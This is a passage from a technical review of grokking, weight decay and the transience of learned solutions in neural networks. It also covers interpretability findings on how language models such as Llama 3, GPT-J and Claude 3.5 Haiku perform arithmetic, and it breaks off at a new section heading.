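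For d random inputs and N training examples, with λ = d/N below 1, Levi and colleagues derive an approximate delay of

ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²).

With 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives about 41 steps for 10,000 examples and about 56,000 steps for 1,111. As in modular arithmetic, the longest delays occur when there are barely enough data to generalize. Accuracy jumps suddenly because it counts an output as correct when its error falls below a chosen threshold, but nothing special happens to the loss at that point.

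*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes a model whose learned features change, although its output is still linear in the input. Each input contains one weak but perfectly reliable signal and hundreds of random numbers. The model multiplies the signal by the product of two weights and each random number by a single weight. It quickly fits the training labels using the random numbers, which partly match the labels by chance. The signal's coefficient grows slowly because the gradient for each of its two weights is proportional to the other weight, so both gradients are tiny while the weights are small. Much later the signal dominates and test accuracy rises, even without weight decay.

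In this model, weight decay can even prevent grokking. With a signal strength of 0.01, 400 examples and 360 random numbers per input, a decay of 0.001 drove the signal's coefficient to zero. With weaker decay, the model reached 95% test accuracy. Gning and Dohmatob found that having nearly as many random numbers as examples also delayed grokking. The model had already learned the signal, but the random numbers still influenced its predictions and kept its test accuracy down.

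*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) produced a delayed fall in test error in another way, by trapping a network in a poorer solution. The three-layer linear network started in a state that captured only one of two patterns in the data. Weight decay made this state a trap because adding the second pattern would first raise the total loss. Random variation between training batches eventually carried the network out. In the main experiment, the network was trapped for about 5,500 epochs, while one with random starting weights needed about ten. The result is artificial because Ersoy and Wiesner set the trap deliberately, but it shows that weight decay can hold a network in a poorer solution, which is a problem for premise 3.

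*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports similar curves in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that uses no neural network, and finds that adding uninformative inputs lengthens the delay before generalization. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) shows that grokking can occur without weight decay, slingshots or rounding errors. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that the term "grokking" may cover several unrelated phenomena.

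A delayed rise in test accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a model has changed its algorithm. For modular addition, the evidence for such a change comes from examining the weights and intervening on them. Prieto and colleagues made a first check of this kind, which they describe as superficial, on a network that had grokked with StableMax and no weight decay. Its output weights were concentrated in a few frequencies, as Fourier multiplication requires. If a language model improved late in training, we would need comparable evidence to conclude that an algorithm had replaced its heuristics.

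### Four meanings of simplicity

The transience claim relies on a pressure towards simplicity, but researchers use "simplicity" to mean several properties. A solution may have a small norm, or it may be sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero. It may have low rank, meaning that a table of weights combines only a few independent patterns. Or it may have a short description, which is what Marty and colleagues mean when they treat learning as compression. Three 10 × 10 tables of numbers show that a table can have one of these properties without having another.

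| Table | Norm | Nonzero entries | Rank | Short description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 3.2 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 1 everywhere | 10 | 100 | 1 | Yes |
| Random numbers of typical size 0.01 | about 0.1 | 100 | 10 | No |

The random table has by far the smallest norm, though it is the most complex in every other sense.

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, show that the choice of penalty determines which structure a model finds. Directly minimizing the number of nonzero weights or the rank is computationally intractable, so they used two standard substitutes. The L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights and favours sparsity. The nuclear norm sums the strengths of a matrix's independent patterns and favours low rank.

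In one experiment, the model had to recover 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With a weak L1 penalty, it fitted the measurements early but recovered the numbers much later. In another, it had to complete a 10 × 10 table of rank 2 from 70 of its entries. With a nuclear norm penalty, it fitted the known entries early but filled in the missing ones correctly much later. An L1 penalty did not lead to grokking on such tables unless they were extremely sparse. For all these penalties, the delay was inversely proportional to the learning rate times the penalty's strength, as with weight decay.

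With ordinary weight decay and large starting weights, the test error also fell abruptly long after the model had fitted the training data, but the model settled on a wrong solution. The team calls this "grokking without understanding". A sudden late improvement can reflect a shrinking weight norm even when the model has not learned the true structure.

The design of the model can replace an explicit penalty. When the team wrote each of the 100 unknown numbers as a product of two or more weights and started with small weights, gradient descent found the sparse solution without a penalty. Products of small weights grow slowly at first, much like uv in the model of Gning and Dohmatob, so only the numbers that the data strongly support become large.

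The L1 penalty has a less consistent effect on modular addition. Notsawo and colleagues found that a small network without attention grokked with an L1 penalty, a nuclear norm penalty or weight decay. With the L1 penalty, the ordinary (L2) norm of the weights rose even as the network generalized. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues never grokked with an L1 penalty, but some did with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Nanda and colleagues suspect that Fourier multiplication must be spread across many neurons, which dropout encourages and an L1 penalty discourages. Prieto and colleagues suggest instead that the L1 penalty may be too weak to stop large weights from growing, because it pulls equally hard on large and small weights. Nanda and colleagues tried only three strengths, from 1 to 100, so an unsuitable setting could also explain the failure.

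A network can learn a simple rule without having simple weights. Xu's networks performed addition and multiplication correctly, but their weight matrices had full rank, and setting small weights to zero or reducing the rank destroyed their accuracy. Fourier multiplication can be written in three lines of trigonometry, yet a network may spread it over hundreds of neurons. Whether a penalty on the weights favours a short rule therefore depends on how the network encodes it.

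## How often the change happens and whether it lasts

Even when some pressure favours a general solution, gradient descent still has to reach it (premise 3), and further training must not undo it (premise 4). Testing premise 3 requires many runs of the same experiment, and testing premise 4 requires runs that continue long after the network has generalized.

### One small network, many runs

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with only 11,856 weights to add modulo 10, using 80 of the 100 possible sums. Ootani repeated each experiment with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, and counted a run as a success if its accuracy on the held-out sums ever reached 70%.

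| Weight decay | Successful runs | Mean best accuracy on held-out sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 2% |

Ootani reports ten runs per setting, but ten runs cannot produce a rate of 27%. That figure matches a separate experiment with the same decay, in which 81 of 300 runs succeeded. A rate from ten runs is uncertain by 15 to 30 percentage points, so the first two rows may not differ, but the peak at 0.1 is still clear. At that setting, training accuracy was never far ahead of test accuracy, so the 90% measures how often the network finds a general solution rather than how often it switches to one after memorizing.

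Rounding differences also changed the outcomes of individual runs. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Ootani changed the order by using four processor threads instead of one, and kept the seeds the same. The outcome flipped in 49 of 300 runs. One run's best accuracy fell from 80% to zero, and another's rose from 25% to 100%. Total successes changed little, from 74 to 81. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor flipped 19 of 100 runs, with totals of 86 and 85 successes.

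A failed run is therefore weak evidence that a network cannot generalize. If one run in five succeeds, five runs will all fail about a third of the time. Even ten failures may be due to the settings rather than the task. For the formula ab + cd modulo 10, none of ten runs succeeded when the network trained on about 8% of the table, but all five runs succeeded when it trained on 40%.

### Too little weight decay and too much

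Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found that a similar range of weight decay values worked in larger networks. They trained a four-layer network without attention on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, with three seeds per setting and up to 400,000 steps. The last column below shows their weight decay multiplied by the average delay.

| Weight decay | Seeds that generalized | Average delay (steps) | Decay × delay |
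|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,300 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,300 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The last column is nearly constant, so halving the decay roughly doubles the delay, as one would expect if the change can't happen until the weights have shrunk. If this pattern holds, a decay of 0.00001 would need about 2.2 million steps. The runs in the first row may have failed only because they were too short.

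Unlike the other networks that failed, those in the last row did not even fit their training data within 60,000 steps, although networks with a decay of 0.0005 fit theirs in about 2,000.

A small invented example shows why strong decay prevents learning altogether. Suppose there are n possible answers, and the correct logit leads all the others by z = uv, the product of two weights. For a given lead, the squared norm u² + v² is smallest when u = v, and it then equals 2z. With weight decay of strength λ, training minimizes

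ln(1 + (n − 1)e^(−z)) + λz.

The first term is the cross-entropy. If p is the probability of the correct answer, raising z lowers this term at a rate of 1 − p and raises the second term at a rate of λ. Training settles where the two rates are equal, at p = 1 − λ. The correct answer therefore ends up with a probability of 0.99 at a decay of 0.01, and 0.5 at a decay of 0.5. With ten possible answers, guessing gives a probability of 0.1, so at a decay of 0.9 or more, any z above zero raises the second term by more than it lowers the first, and both weights shrink to zero. More training steps would not change this, because zero is then the minimum of the objective.

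If a circuit needs ten times the squared norm for the same lead, the limit on weight decay falls from 0.9 to 0.09. Memorizing a large dataset needs a larger norm than the general algorithm does, so memorization becomes impossible at a weaker decay. Between the two limits, a general solution still reduces the loss by more than its weight penalty adds, but the network has to find it without memorizing first.

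How much decay is too much also depends on the optimizer. A transformer that Manir and Rupa trained with AdamW generalized with all three seeds at a decay of λ = 5, which is 5,000 times the best value for the network above. AdamW can change a weight by about the learning rate η in each step, even when gradients are tiny. Decay shrinks the weight by ηλ times its size in each step, so the two effects balance when the weight is about 1/λ, or 0.2 for λ = 5. Plain gradient descent makes much smaller changes when gradients are small, so decay must be much weaker to leave the weights large enough to be useful.

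Width may matter as well. Ootani also used AdamW, but Ootani's network learned nothing at a weight decay of 1. Each of its logits is a sum of only 16 products, compared with 512 in Manir and Rupa's transformer, so weights of the same size give it much smaller logits.

Too much weight decay can make it look as if depth prevents a network from generalizing. Manir and Rupa found that two-layer networks generalized with four of five seeds, four-layer networks with none, and eight-layer networks with normalization and shortcuts around each layer with three. They conclude that deeper networks need such stabilizing features. But the four-layer networks had a weight decay of 0.002 and never fitted their training data. Wider four-layer networks with a quarter of that decay and a higher learning rate generalized with all five seeds, without shortcuts or normalization.

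### The effects of data and model size

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, varied several settings at once. The sweep covered 384 combinations of task, width, share of the table, learning rate and weight decay, nearly all with a single seed. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. In those, the number of steps T was roughly proportional to

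H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64),

where H is the width, D the share of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the training data cuts the time to about a quarter. Doubling the decay divides it by 1.6, doubling the learning rate by 1.4 and doubling the width by only 1.2. When Kataria left out one value of a setting and predicted its runs from the others, using an extended version of the formula, the typical prediction was off by a factor of about 1.5.

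Decay and learning rate affect T less strongly than the norm-separation law of Truong and colleagues would predict. Under that law, the delay is inversely proportional to each. The likely reasons for the difference are that T also includes the time before memorization, and that the sweep includes runs trained on 97% of the table, where there is little delay to shorten.

Kataria also conjectures that below a decay of about 1, memorization is stable and generalization is suppressed however long training lasts. Nearly all runs at or above that value generalized, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. But the evidence does not support a strict boundary. Many runs at 0.1 generalized, including all five repeats of one configuration. The runs that did not generalize stopped at 150,000 steps, and some may have needed longer, since the formula predicts slower generalization at weaker decay.

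Width has little effect on how soon a network generalizes, but a network's size affects whether it memorizes first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) compared how long small transformers take to learn modular division from half the table (the generalization time) with how long networks of the same size take to learn equally many random answers (the memorization time).

Song and Ye estimate that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per weight. Half of the division table modulo 113 contains about 43,300 bits if one treats the answers as random, so a network needs roughly 55,000 weights to memorize it. Somewhat larger networks still generalized without delay instead of grokking, because they could memorize the answers but only too slowly. By their fit, random answers that fill half of a network's capacity take about 3,100 epochs to memorize, while answers that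 fill a tenth take about 37. As networks grow, memorization speeds up more than generalization does, so past some size networks memorize first.

The network size at which the two times were equal almost perfectly predicted how ten prime moduli ranked by the size at which grokking began, though the actual sizes were typically about a third smaller. The fitted curves also implied that no network size would grok with every seed for primes above about 168. The actual limit was somewhat higher, as Song and Ye found five cases of grokking with every seed at primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

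Here "no grokking" means no consistent delay in generalization, not a failure to learn. A network that learns the rule before it can memorize the table satisfies premise 3 directly. But it provides no evidence that training would replace an established solution, which the transience claim requires.

### Networks that stop generalizing

Ootani scored each run by its best accuracy, so a network that generalized and later lost the ability would still count as a success. To see whether this happens, Prakash and Martin (2026) continued two familiar experiments for up to ten million steps. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* reports a late loss of generalization, which they call "anti-grokking".

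The first network had three layers and learned to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 images, without weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. The second was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. Its test accuracy averaged 97% while it generalized and 68% afterwards. Both networks kept much of their ability, although Prakash and Martin describe the collapse as a return to chance. Guessing would give 10% on the digits and less than 1% on the sums.

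This decline happened on unchanged training data, whereas ungrokking follows a cut in the data. A weight decay of 0.01 largely prevented the decline in the digit network, whose accuracy fell only slightly from its peak and then stayed steady for a long time. The comparison covers only the digit task, so it is unclear how much weight decay would reduce the decline in the transformer.

A collapsed network and one that has only memorized its examples can have similar accuracy. To compare their internals, Prakash and Martin shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys any pattern but keeps the values. The eigenvalues of a shuffled matrix, which describe how strongly it stretches its inputs, should not exceed a predictable limit. They call an eigenvalue far above that limit a correlation trap, and a few extremely large weights can cause one.

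| | Early memorization | Best generalization | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: average traps in first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Digits: strongest pattern in first layer | noise | smooth ring | shape like an 8 |
| Sums: average traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Sums: test accuracy of the network examined | 13% | 100% | 60% |
| Sums: share of embedding in the three main frequencies | 28% | 89% | 12% |

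The digit network seems to have started memorizing again, but in a new way. Some of its first-layer weights formed recognizable digits, which Prakash and Martin interpret as copies of typical training images. During early memorization, the same weights had looked like noise.

They describe the transformer's collapse as "catastrophic forgetting", but their measurements are also consistent with the general algorithm surviving while other components interfered with its answers. When they averaged the logits by each candidate's distance from the correct answer, the same three frequencies dominated as before the collapse, and the largest had about 48 times as much power. The network's attention also still treated the two numbers alike, which it had not done during early memorization. One could test whether the algorithm survived by keeping only the three main frequencies in the logits, as Nanda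 and colleagues did, and checking whether accuracy recovers.

The cause of the extreme weights is also unsettled. Softmax collapse cannot be the cause, because the digit network used a squared-error loss. Slingshots could be the cause, because it trained with Adam's small default ε and no weight decay, the conditions in which Thilak and colleagues observed them. Whatever the cause, premise 4 can fail for a network that continues to train on the same data.

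### When the general strategy is the temporary one

Something seems to have gone wrong late in training in the collapsed networks, but a general ability can also fade while training proceeds normally. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) observed this for in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the input without any change to the weights.

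Researchers showed transformers eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the matching images or store each character's label in its weights. To tell the two strategies apart, the researchers replaced the labels with 0s and 1s assigned at random in each sequence. Only copying can then give more than 50% accuracy.

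The models first learned to copy labels from the context. With much more training, they gradually lost this ability and relied on stored labels, while the training loss continued to fall. An earlier study with the same settings did not observe this decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning had peaked. Deeper models did not keep the ability for longer. Singh and colleagues call the change "in a sense" the opposite of grokking, because copying, unlike relying on stored labels, works for labels that the model has never seen.

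With a moderate penalty on squared weights (weight decay), in-context learning lasted for the whole experiment, which suggests that copying needs a smaller weight norm than storing thousands of labels. With a stronger penalty it still faded, but stored labels did not replace it. Applying weight decay to the feedforward layers or the image encoder prevented the fading, but applying it only to the attention layers did not. Other researchers have found stored facts in feedforward layers.

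In a follow-up study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined why the models learn to copy at all if they later stop. They used a two-layer transformer and only two labelled images per sequence. The model's final strategy was a hybrid. It recalls which label goes with a character but can output that label only if it appears in the sequence.

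The two strategies use the same second layer. In the copying strategy, the first layer attaches information about each image to the label that follows it, and the second layer finds the label whose image matches the new one and copies it to the output. In the hybrid strategy, the first layer processes each label by itself, and the second layer finds the label that training has associated with the new image. The strategies therefore compete for the first layer, but learning either one helps form the second. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training.

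They also trained a model on data on which only copying would work, and it barely learned. When they gave it the trained second layer from a model that had ended up with the hybrid strategy, it learned to copy quickly. The later strategy thus helps the earlier one appear. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

Their mathematical model of this uses four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d. The copying strategy has an error E₁ that depends on a, b and c, and the hybrid has an error E₂ that depends on d, b and c. Training minimizes

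(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖².

The shared lists b and c stand for the second layer, and the last term represents competition for the first layer. Because d is longer than a, d takes longer to learn, so copying appears first. But with the constant μ, copying always leaves some loss. The total loss can reach zero only if E₂ is zero and a has disappeared. If μ is zero, either strategy can remove the loss, and the one learned faster stays.

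This suggested a way to make copying permanent. The example and the new image normally show the same character drawn by different people, so they don't match exactly. When Singh and colleagues used the identical image for both, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model, although that run was too short for in-context learning to disappear completely even with ordinary data. Changing the data this way preserved the general strategy without an added penalty on the weights.

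In other tasks, in-context learning appears late. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict points on a wave that changed gradually during training. The models first stored an approximate wave in their weights, and only later learned to work out the current wave from the examples in the input. The researchers also trained models to label characters. They measured how hard each strategy was to learn by adding up the loss over training, and in both tasks the easier strategy came first. Reducing the number of characters from 1,623 to 100 made the labels easier to store, and the models then began with stored labels and later switched to copying labels from the input.

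### What longer training can promise

More training steps bring a network closer to the solution that its data, loss and weight decay together favour, provided that training can reach it. In the character task, both strategies could label the training images correctly, and a small difference in the remaining loss was apparently enough to determine which one the network ended up using.

The same could happen between a general circuit and a bag of heuristics that is right on all the training examples. If the general circuit matches inputs imprecisely, training could favor heuristics that produce larger logits.

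Training accuracy and training loss would not show this. Anyone who trains a model for longer in the hope that it will develop a coherent world model therefore needs to keep testing it on inputs where the possible solutions give different outputs, and to save checkpoints in case an earlier one is better than the last.

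## Heuristics in the arithmetic of language models

Premise 5 of the transience claim is that general solutions replace heuristics during training, as they replace memorized tables. Most of the grokking experiments cannot test this premise because their networks started from memorized tables. Language models offer a better test, at least for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models use a bag of heuristics to produce answers such as 226 − 68 = 158. They also tracked one model's heuristics through most of its training.

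### One subtraction inside Llama 3

The models studied were the versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had extra training on arithmetic. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =". The numbers went up to 300, and these models process each one as a single token.

The researchers used activation patching to find the parts of a model that matter. They ran the model on 226 − 68, replaced one component's output with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much probability moved from 158 to 38. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the important components were the feedforward layers (the blocks of neurons) and a few attention heads. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. With the other components held at their average outputs, this circuit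 of feedforward layers and heads reproduced about 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer.

When the model computes 226 − 68, neurons in the first layer respond to properties of single numbers. One is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Attention heads then copy information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position. From about the middle of the network onwards, feedforward neurons at that position make the answer more likely, including one that responds to results between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and mostly pass a feature on to later layers. Many neurons are inactive for this subtraction, such as one for results divisible by 8 and one that raises the logit of 0 when both numbers are equal.

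No single rule identifies 158, but a few rules together can. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of all answers from 150 to 180, another raises those of all answers that end in 8, and a third raises those of all answers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. The first two both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178, but the third raises only the score of 158 among these.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the middle and late layers' role in the arithmetic. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to that operation.

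### How strong the evidence for heuristics is

Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons using a list of candidate rules. A rule might require that a number in the problem or the result lie in a certain range, leave a certain remainder when divided, or contain certain digits. To test a neuron against a rule that covered k problems, they took the k problems on which the neuron was most active or, for some rules, the k on which it most supported the right answer. They matched the neuron to the rule if the rule covered at least 60% of those problems. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one rule.

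That percentage shows that most of these neurons have regular patterns, but by itself it is weak evidence that the model uses those patterns as separate rules. The list contained many overlapping ranges and the remainders for 11 different divisors, a neuron could match several rules, and a match allowed up to 40% exceptions.

The ablations, in which the researchers switched neurons off, are more informative. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems covered by that type's rule, and by less on others. For each problem, the researchers also switched off neurons whose rules fitted it. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit.

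The 8-billion-parameter Llama had applicable heuristics even for problems it got wrong. These problems matched more heuristic neurons on average than the problems it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. Capable models still seemed to rely on heuristics. The 70-billion-parameter Llama solved 97% of the additions and 99% of the multiplications, and ablating its heuristic neurons had a larger effect than in the far less accurate Pythia and GPT-J.

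### The training history of Pythia-6.9B

Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. Nikankin and colleagues examined one every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic performance by their standard, to the final one at step 143,000.

| Comparison at each checkpoint | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the final heuristic neurons that already match the same rule | Rises gradually over training |
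| Contribution of those neurons, relative to all heuristic neurons present at the time | 79% on average |
| Accuracy on previously correct problems after removing 25 matching neurons per layer | Near zero at every checkpoint |

The model therefore built up its final set of heuristics gradually. Some early heuristics later became less important, but they had contributed relatively little. If a rival mechanism had already been producing many of the correct answers, those answers would have survived the ablation in the third comparison. The researchers found no such mechanism at any checkpoint.

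This history is evidence against the transience claim for the 120,000 steps it covers, but it is less informative about longer training. At the end of training, Pythia answered only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions correctly. The networks that grokked had fitted nearly all their training examples before the general circuit took over. If the same order applies to language models, Pythia's training may have ended long before such a change could begin.

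A rival circuit could also have been present but too weak to affect the answers. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, Fourier multiplication grew for thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose. An ablation that measures which neurons currently produce correct answers would probably miss a circuit that had just begun to grow. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models learn simple strategies early, reinforce them and may overfit to them. They leave open whether stronger regularization, such as weight decay, would help.

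### When an algorithm would displace heuristics

The efficiency account of grokking does not cover heuristics like these, which fall between memorization and a general solution. Varma and colleagues write that the account relies on two separate clusters of circuits, memorizing and general, with nothing in between. Test performance changes sharply because training has no intermediate solution to pass through. They expect realistic models to have many kinds of circuits, with widely varying learning speeds and efficiencies. They add that efficiency is harder to define in those models because the circuits do not get every training example right.

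Heuristics fall between the clusters. A heuristic can need much less weight norm than a memorized table because one rule covers many examples. This removes the reason to expect a sudden change, but an algorithm could still replace the heuristics eventually if it needs a smaller norm than they do.

The earlier invented example can be extended to see when that happens. Memorizing needed a squared norm of 0.05 per training example, and the general algorithm needed 100 in total, which made the critical dataset size 2,000. Now suppose a bag of heuristics needs 40 and is right on 90% of the training examples, and the model memorizes the exceptions. For D examples, the total is

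40 + 0.05 × 0.1 × D,

which reaches 100 only at D = 12,000. If the same bag were right on 99% of the examples, the critical size would be 120,000. If it were right on all of them, the algorithm would never become cheaper, no matter how many examples of the same kind the model trained on.

Better heuristics presumably cost something too. Suppose that each time the bag halves its error rate, it needs another 10 units of squared norm. After k halvings, the total is

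40 + 10k + 0.005 × D / 2^k.

| Training examples | Cheapest number of halvings | Squared norm of bag plus exceptions | Squared norm of algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 72.5 | 100 |
| 64,000 | 4 or 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 139.5 | 100 |

Being able to improve in small steps thus raises the critical size from 12,000 to 64,000 examples. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so weight decay would favour the bag of heuristics even if the model trained on all of them. For six-digit numbers, there are practically unlimited examples, so weight decay would favour the algorithm. Heuristics are therefore most likely to persist where the range of problems is small or where they leave few exceptions in the training data.

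Gradient descent must also be able to build the algorithm while heuristics already produce correct answers to most questions. Once heuristics have raised the probability of a correct answer to 0.99, a training example pushes that probability up only about a hundredth as strongly as when the model was guessing. Adding another heuristic lowers the loss immediately, but an incomplete circuit for carrying digits may not lower it at all. Small improvements can therefore keep a model using heuristics even when a complete algorithm would need smaller weights.

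This obstacle disappears if every part of the algorithm is useful by itself, as each frequency is in Fourier multiplication. Such an algorithm can develop from partial rules without performance stalling or getting worse.

Varma and colleagues' experiments near the critical dataset size suggest that intermediate solutions can be temporary. Many networks plateaued at middling test accuracy, some at several levels in turn, before they generalized fully.

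An algorithm for addition also has an advantage in a language model that it lacks in a network trained on one table. The language model has to add in many contexts, and a single adding circuit could serve all of them while adding to the weight norm only once.

### Rotation inside language models

Several studies have found signs of such a circuit, some of them in the same models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) analyzed GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100. Pythia got 77% right and GPT-J 81%, far more than in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which used less helpful prompts and a larger range of numbers.

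They found that the models represent a number a as a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position along the line increases with a, and on a circle of period T, a has the coordinates cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T). To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a problem with a different first number and then inserted the point on the helix for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's actual internal state and 3.09 when they used a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix.

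GPT-J adds in stages. Attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, after the rotation method in small networks, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They also say the models may use the clock together with other methods. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models.

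Finding circular representations of numbers in a model is not enough to establish how it adds. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in the structure they have learned. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence of how Llama 3.1 8B adds, because it traces the computation to particular neurons and shows that the model reuses that computation.

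Researchers asked a language model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 6 + 8 = 14 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle and could rotate around it. When the researchers inserted the internal state from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. It uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays and hours.

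The mechanism centres on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum on its own circle.

Adding up cosines, as in the modular networks, shows what these groups contribute. With equal weights, circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 give the right answer a score of 4 and an answer off by 10 a score of 3.81. Among answers less than 100 apart, adding periods 20 and 50 widens the gap between the right answer and the next-highest score from 0.19 to 2.5. Answers 100 apart remain tied, because 100 is a multiple of every period. This fits an odd error that Feucht and colleagues found when they inserted the state from the August question into an addition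 problem, where the model sometimes produced 114 instead of 14.

Any one of these neurons, taken alone, could be called a heuristic. Two of them form the group with period 2, one active when the sum is odd and the other associated with even sums. Switching off just these two made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Nikankin and colleagues' method would probably classify such neurons as remainder rules. But one formula describes all the groups, so together they count as an algorithm, as the circles of a pizza network do.

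*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes a similar reinterpretation based on digits instead of circles. A neuron that responds to results with remainder 4 when divided by 5 may be sensitive to the last digit, and one that responds to results from 200 to 290 may be sensitive to the higher digits. Each neuron would then be part of a circuit that handles one digit position. The supporting analysis is small and preliminary.

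The reinterpretation does not cover everything Nikankin and colleagues found. They examined four operations and 3,200 neurons for each, while the 28 neurons explain only one layer's part in addition. In GPT-J, the helix also accounted for multiplication and integer division less well than a general-purpose statistical summary of the same internal states. When Llama 3.1 gets a question about months wrong, it has often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. For wrongly answered questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?", inserting the model's internal state into an addition problem produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases.

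### Rough estimates, exact digits and carries

Researchers at Anthropic found another combination of partial rules in 2025, when they traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. A parallel pathway detects the final digits, 6 and 9, and looks up the final digit of their sum, 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

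The two pathways resemble Nikankin and colleagues' range and digit rules, but together they form a procedure that works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. With a reliable enough estimate, it would be a general algorithm for the whole range of numbers. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its explanation was ordinary column addition with a carried 1. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of its method. The tracing is also imperfect evidence, because the method in *Circuit Tracing* follows the computation through a more interpretable replacement that only approximates parts of the original model.

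Longer numbers require carries, and these have been studied in a newer model that writes its answers one digit at a time. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Alibaba's Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it must anticipate carries from columns it has not yet reached. Wen and colleagues found that its internal states vary smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential,

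Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the sums of the digits in the columns to the right, nearest first. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column sums to 14 and the units column to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, as in the correct answer, 651.

On this account, the model estimates Φ with some random error and makes a mistake when the error pushes the estimate past a whole number. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.05, a mistake is practically impossible at Φ = 1.51, but at Φ = 1.98 the model would carry 2 instead of 1 about a third of the time. The mistakes did cluster in the transition zones between neighbouring digits, and simple classifiers could often read the correct digit from the model's internal state even when it wrote the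 wrong one.

A model can thus apply one rule to every column and still fail on a predictable set of inputs, as a heuristic would, so errors alone do not show that it lacks a procedure. More training might reduce these errors by making the estimate more precise, without replacing the mechanism.

### Comparing quantities with units

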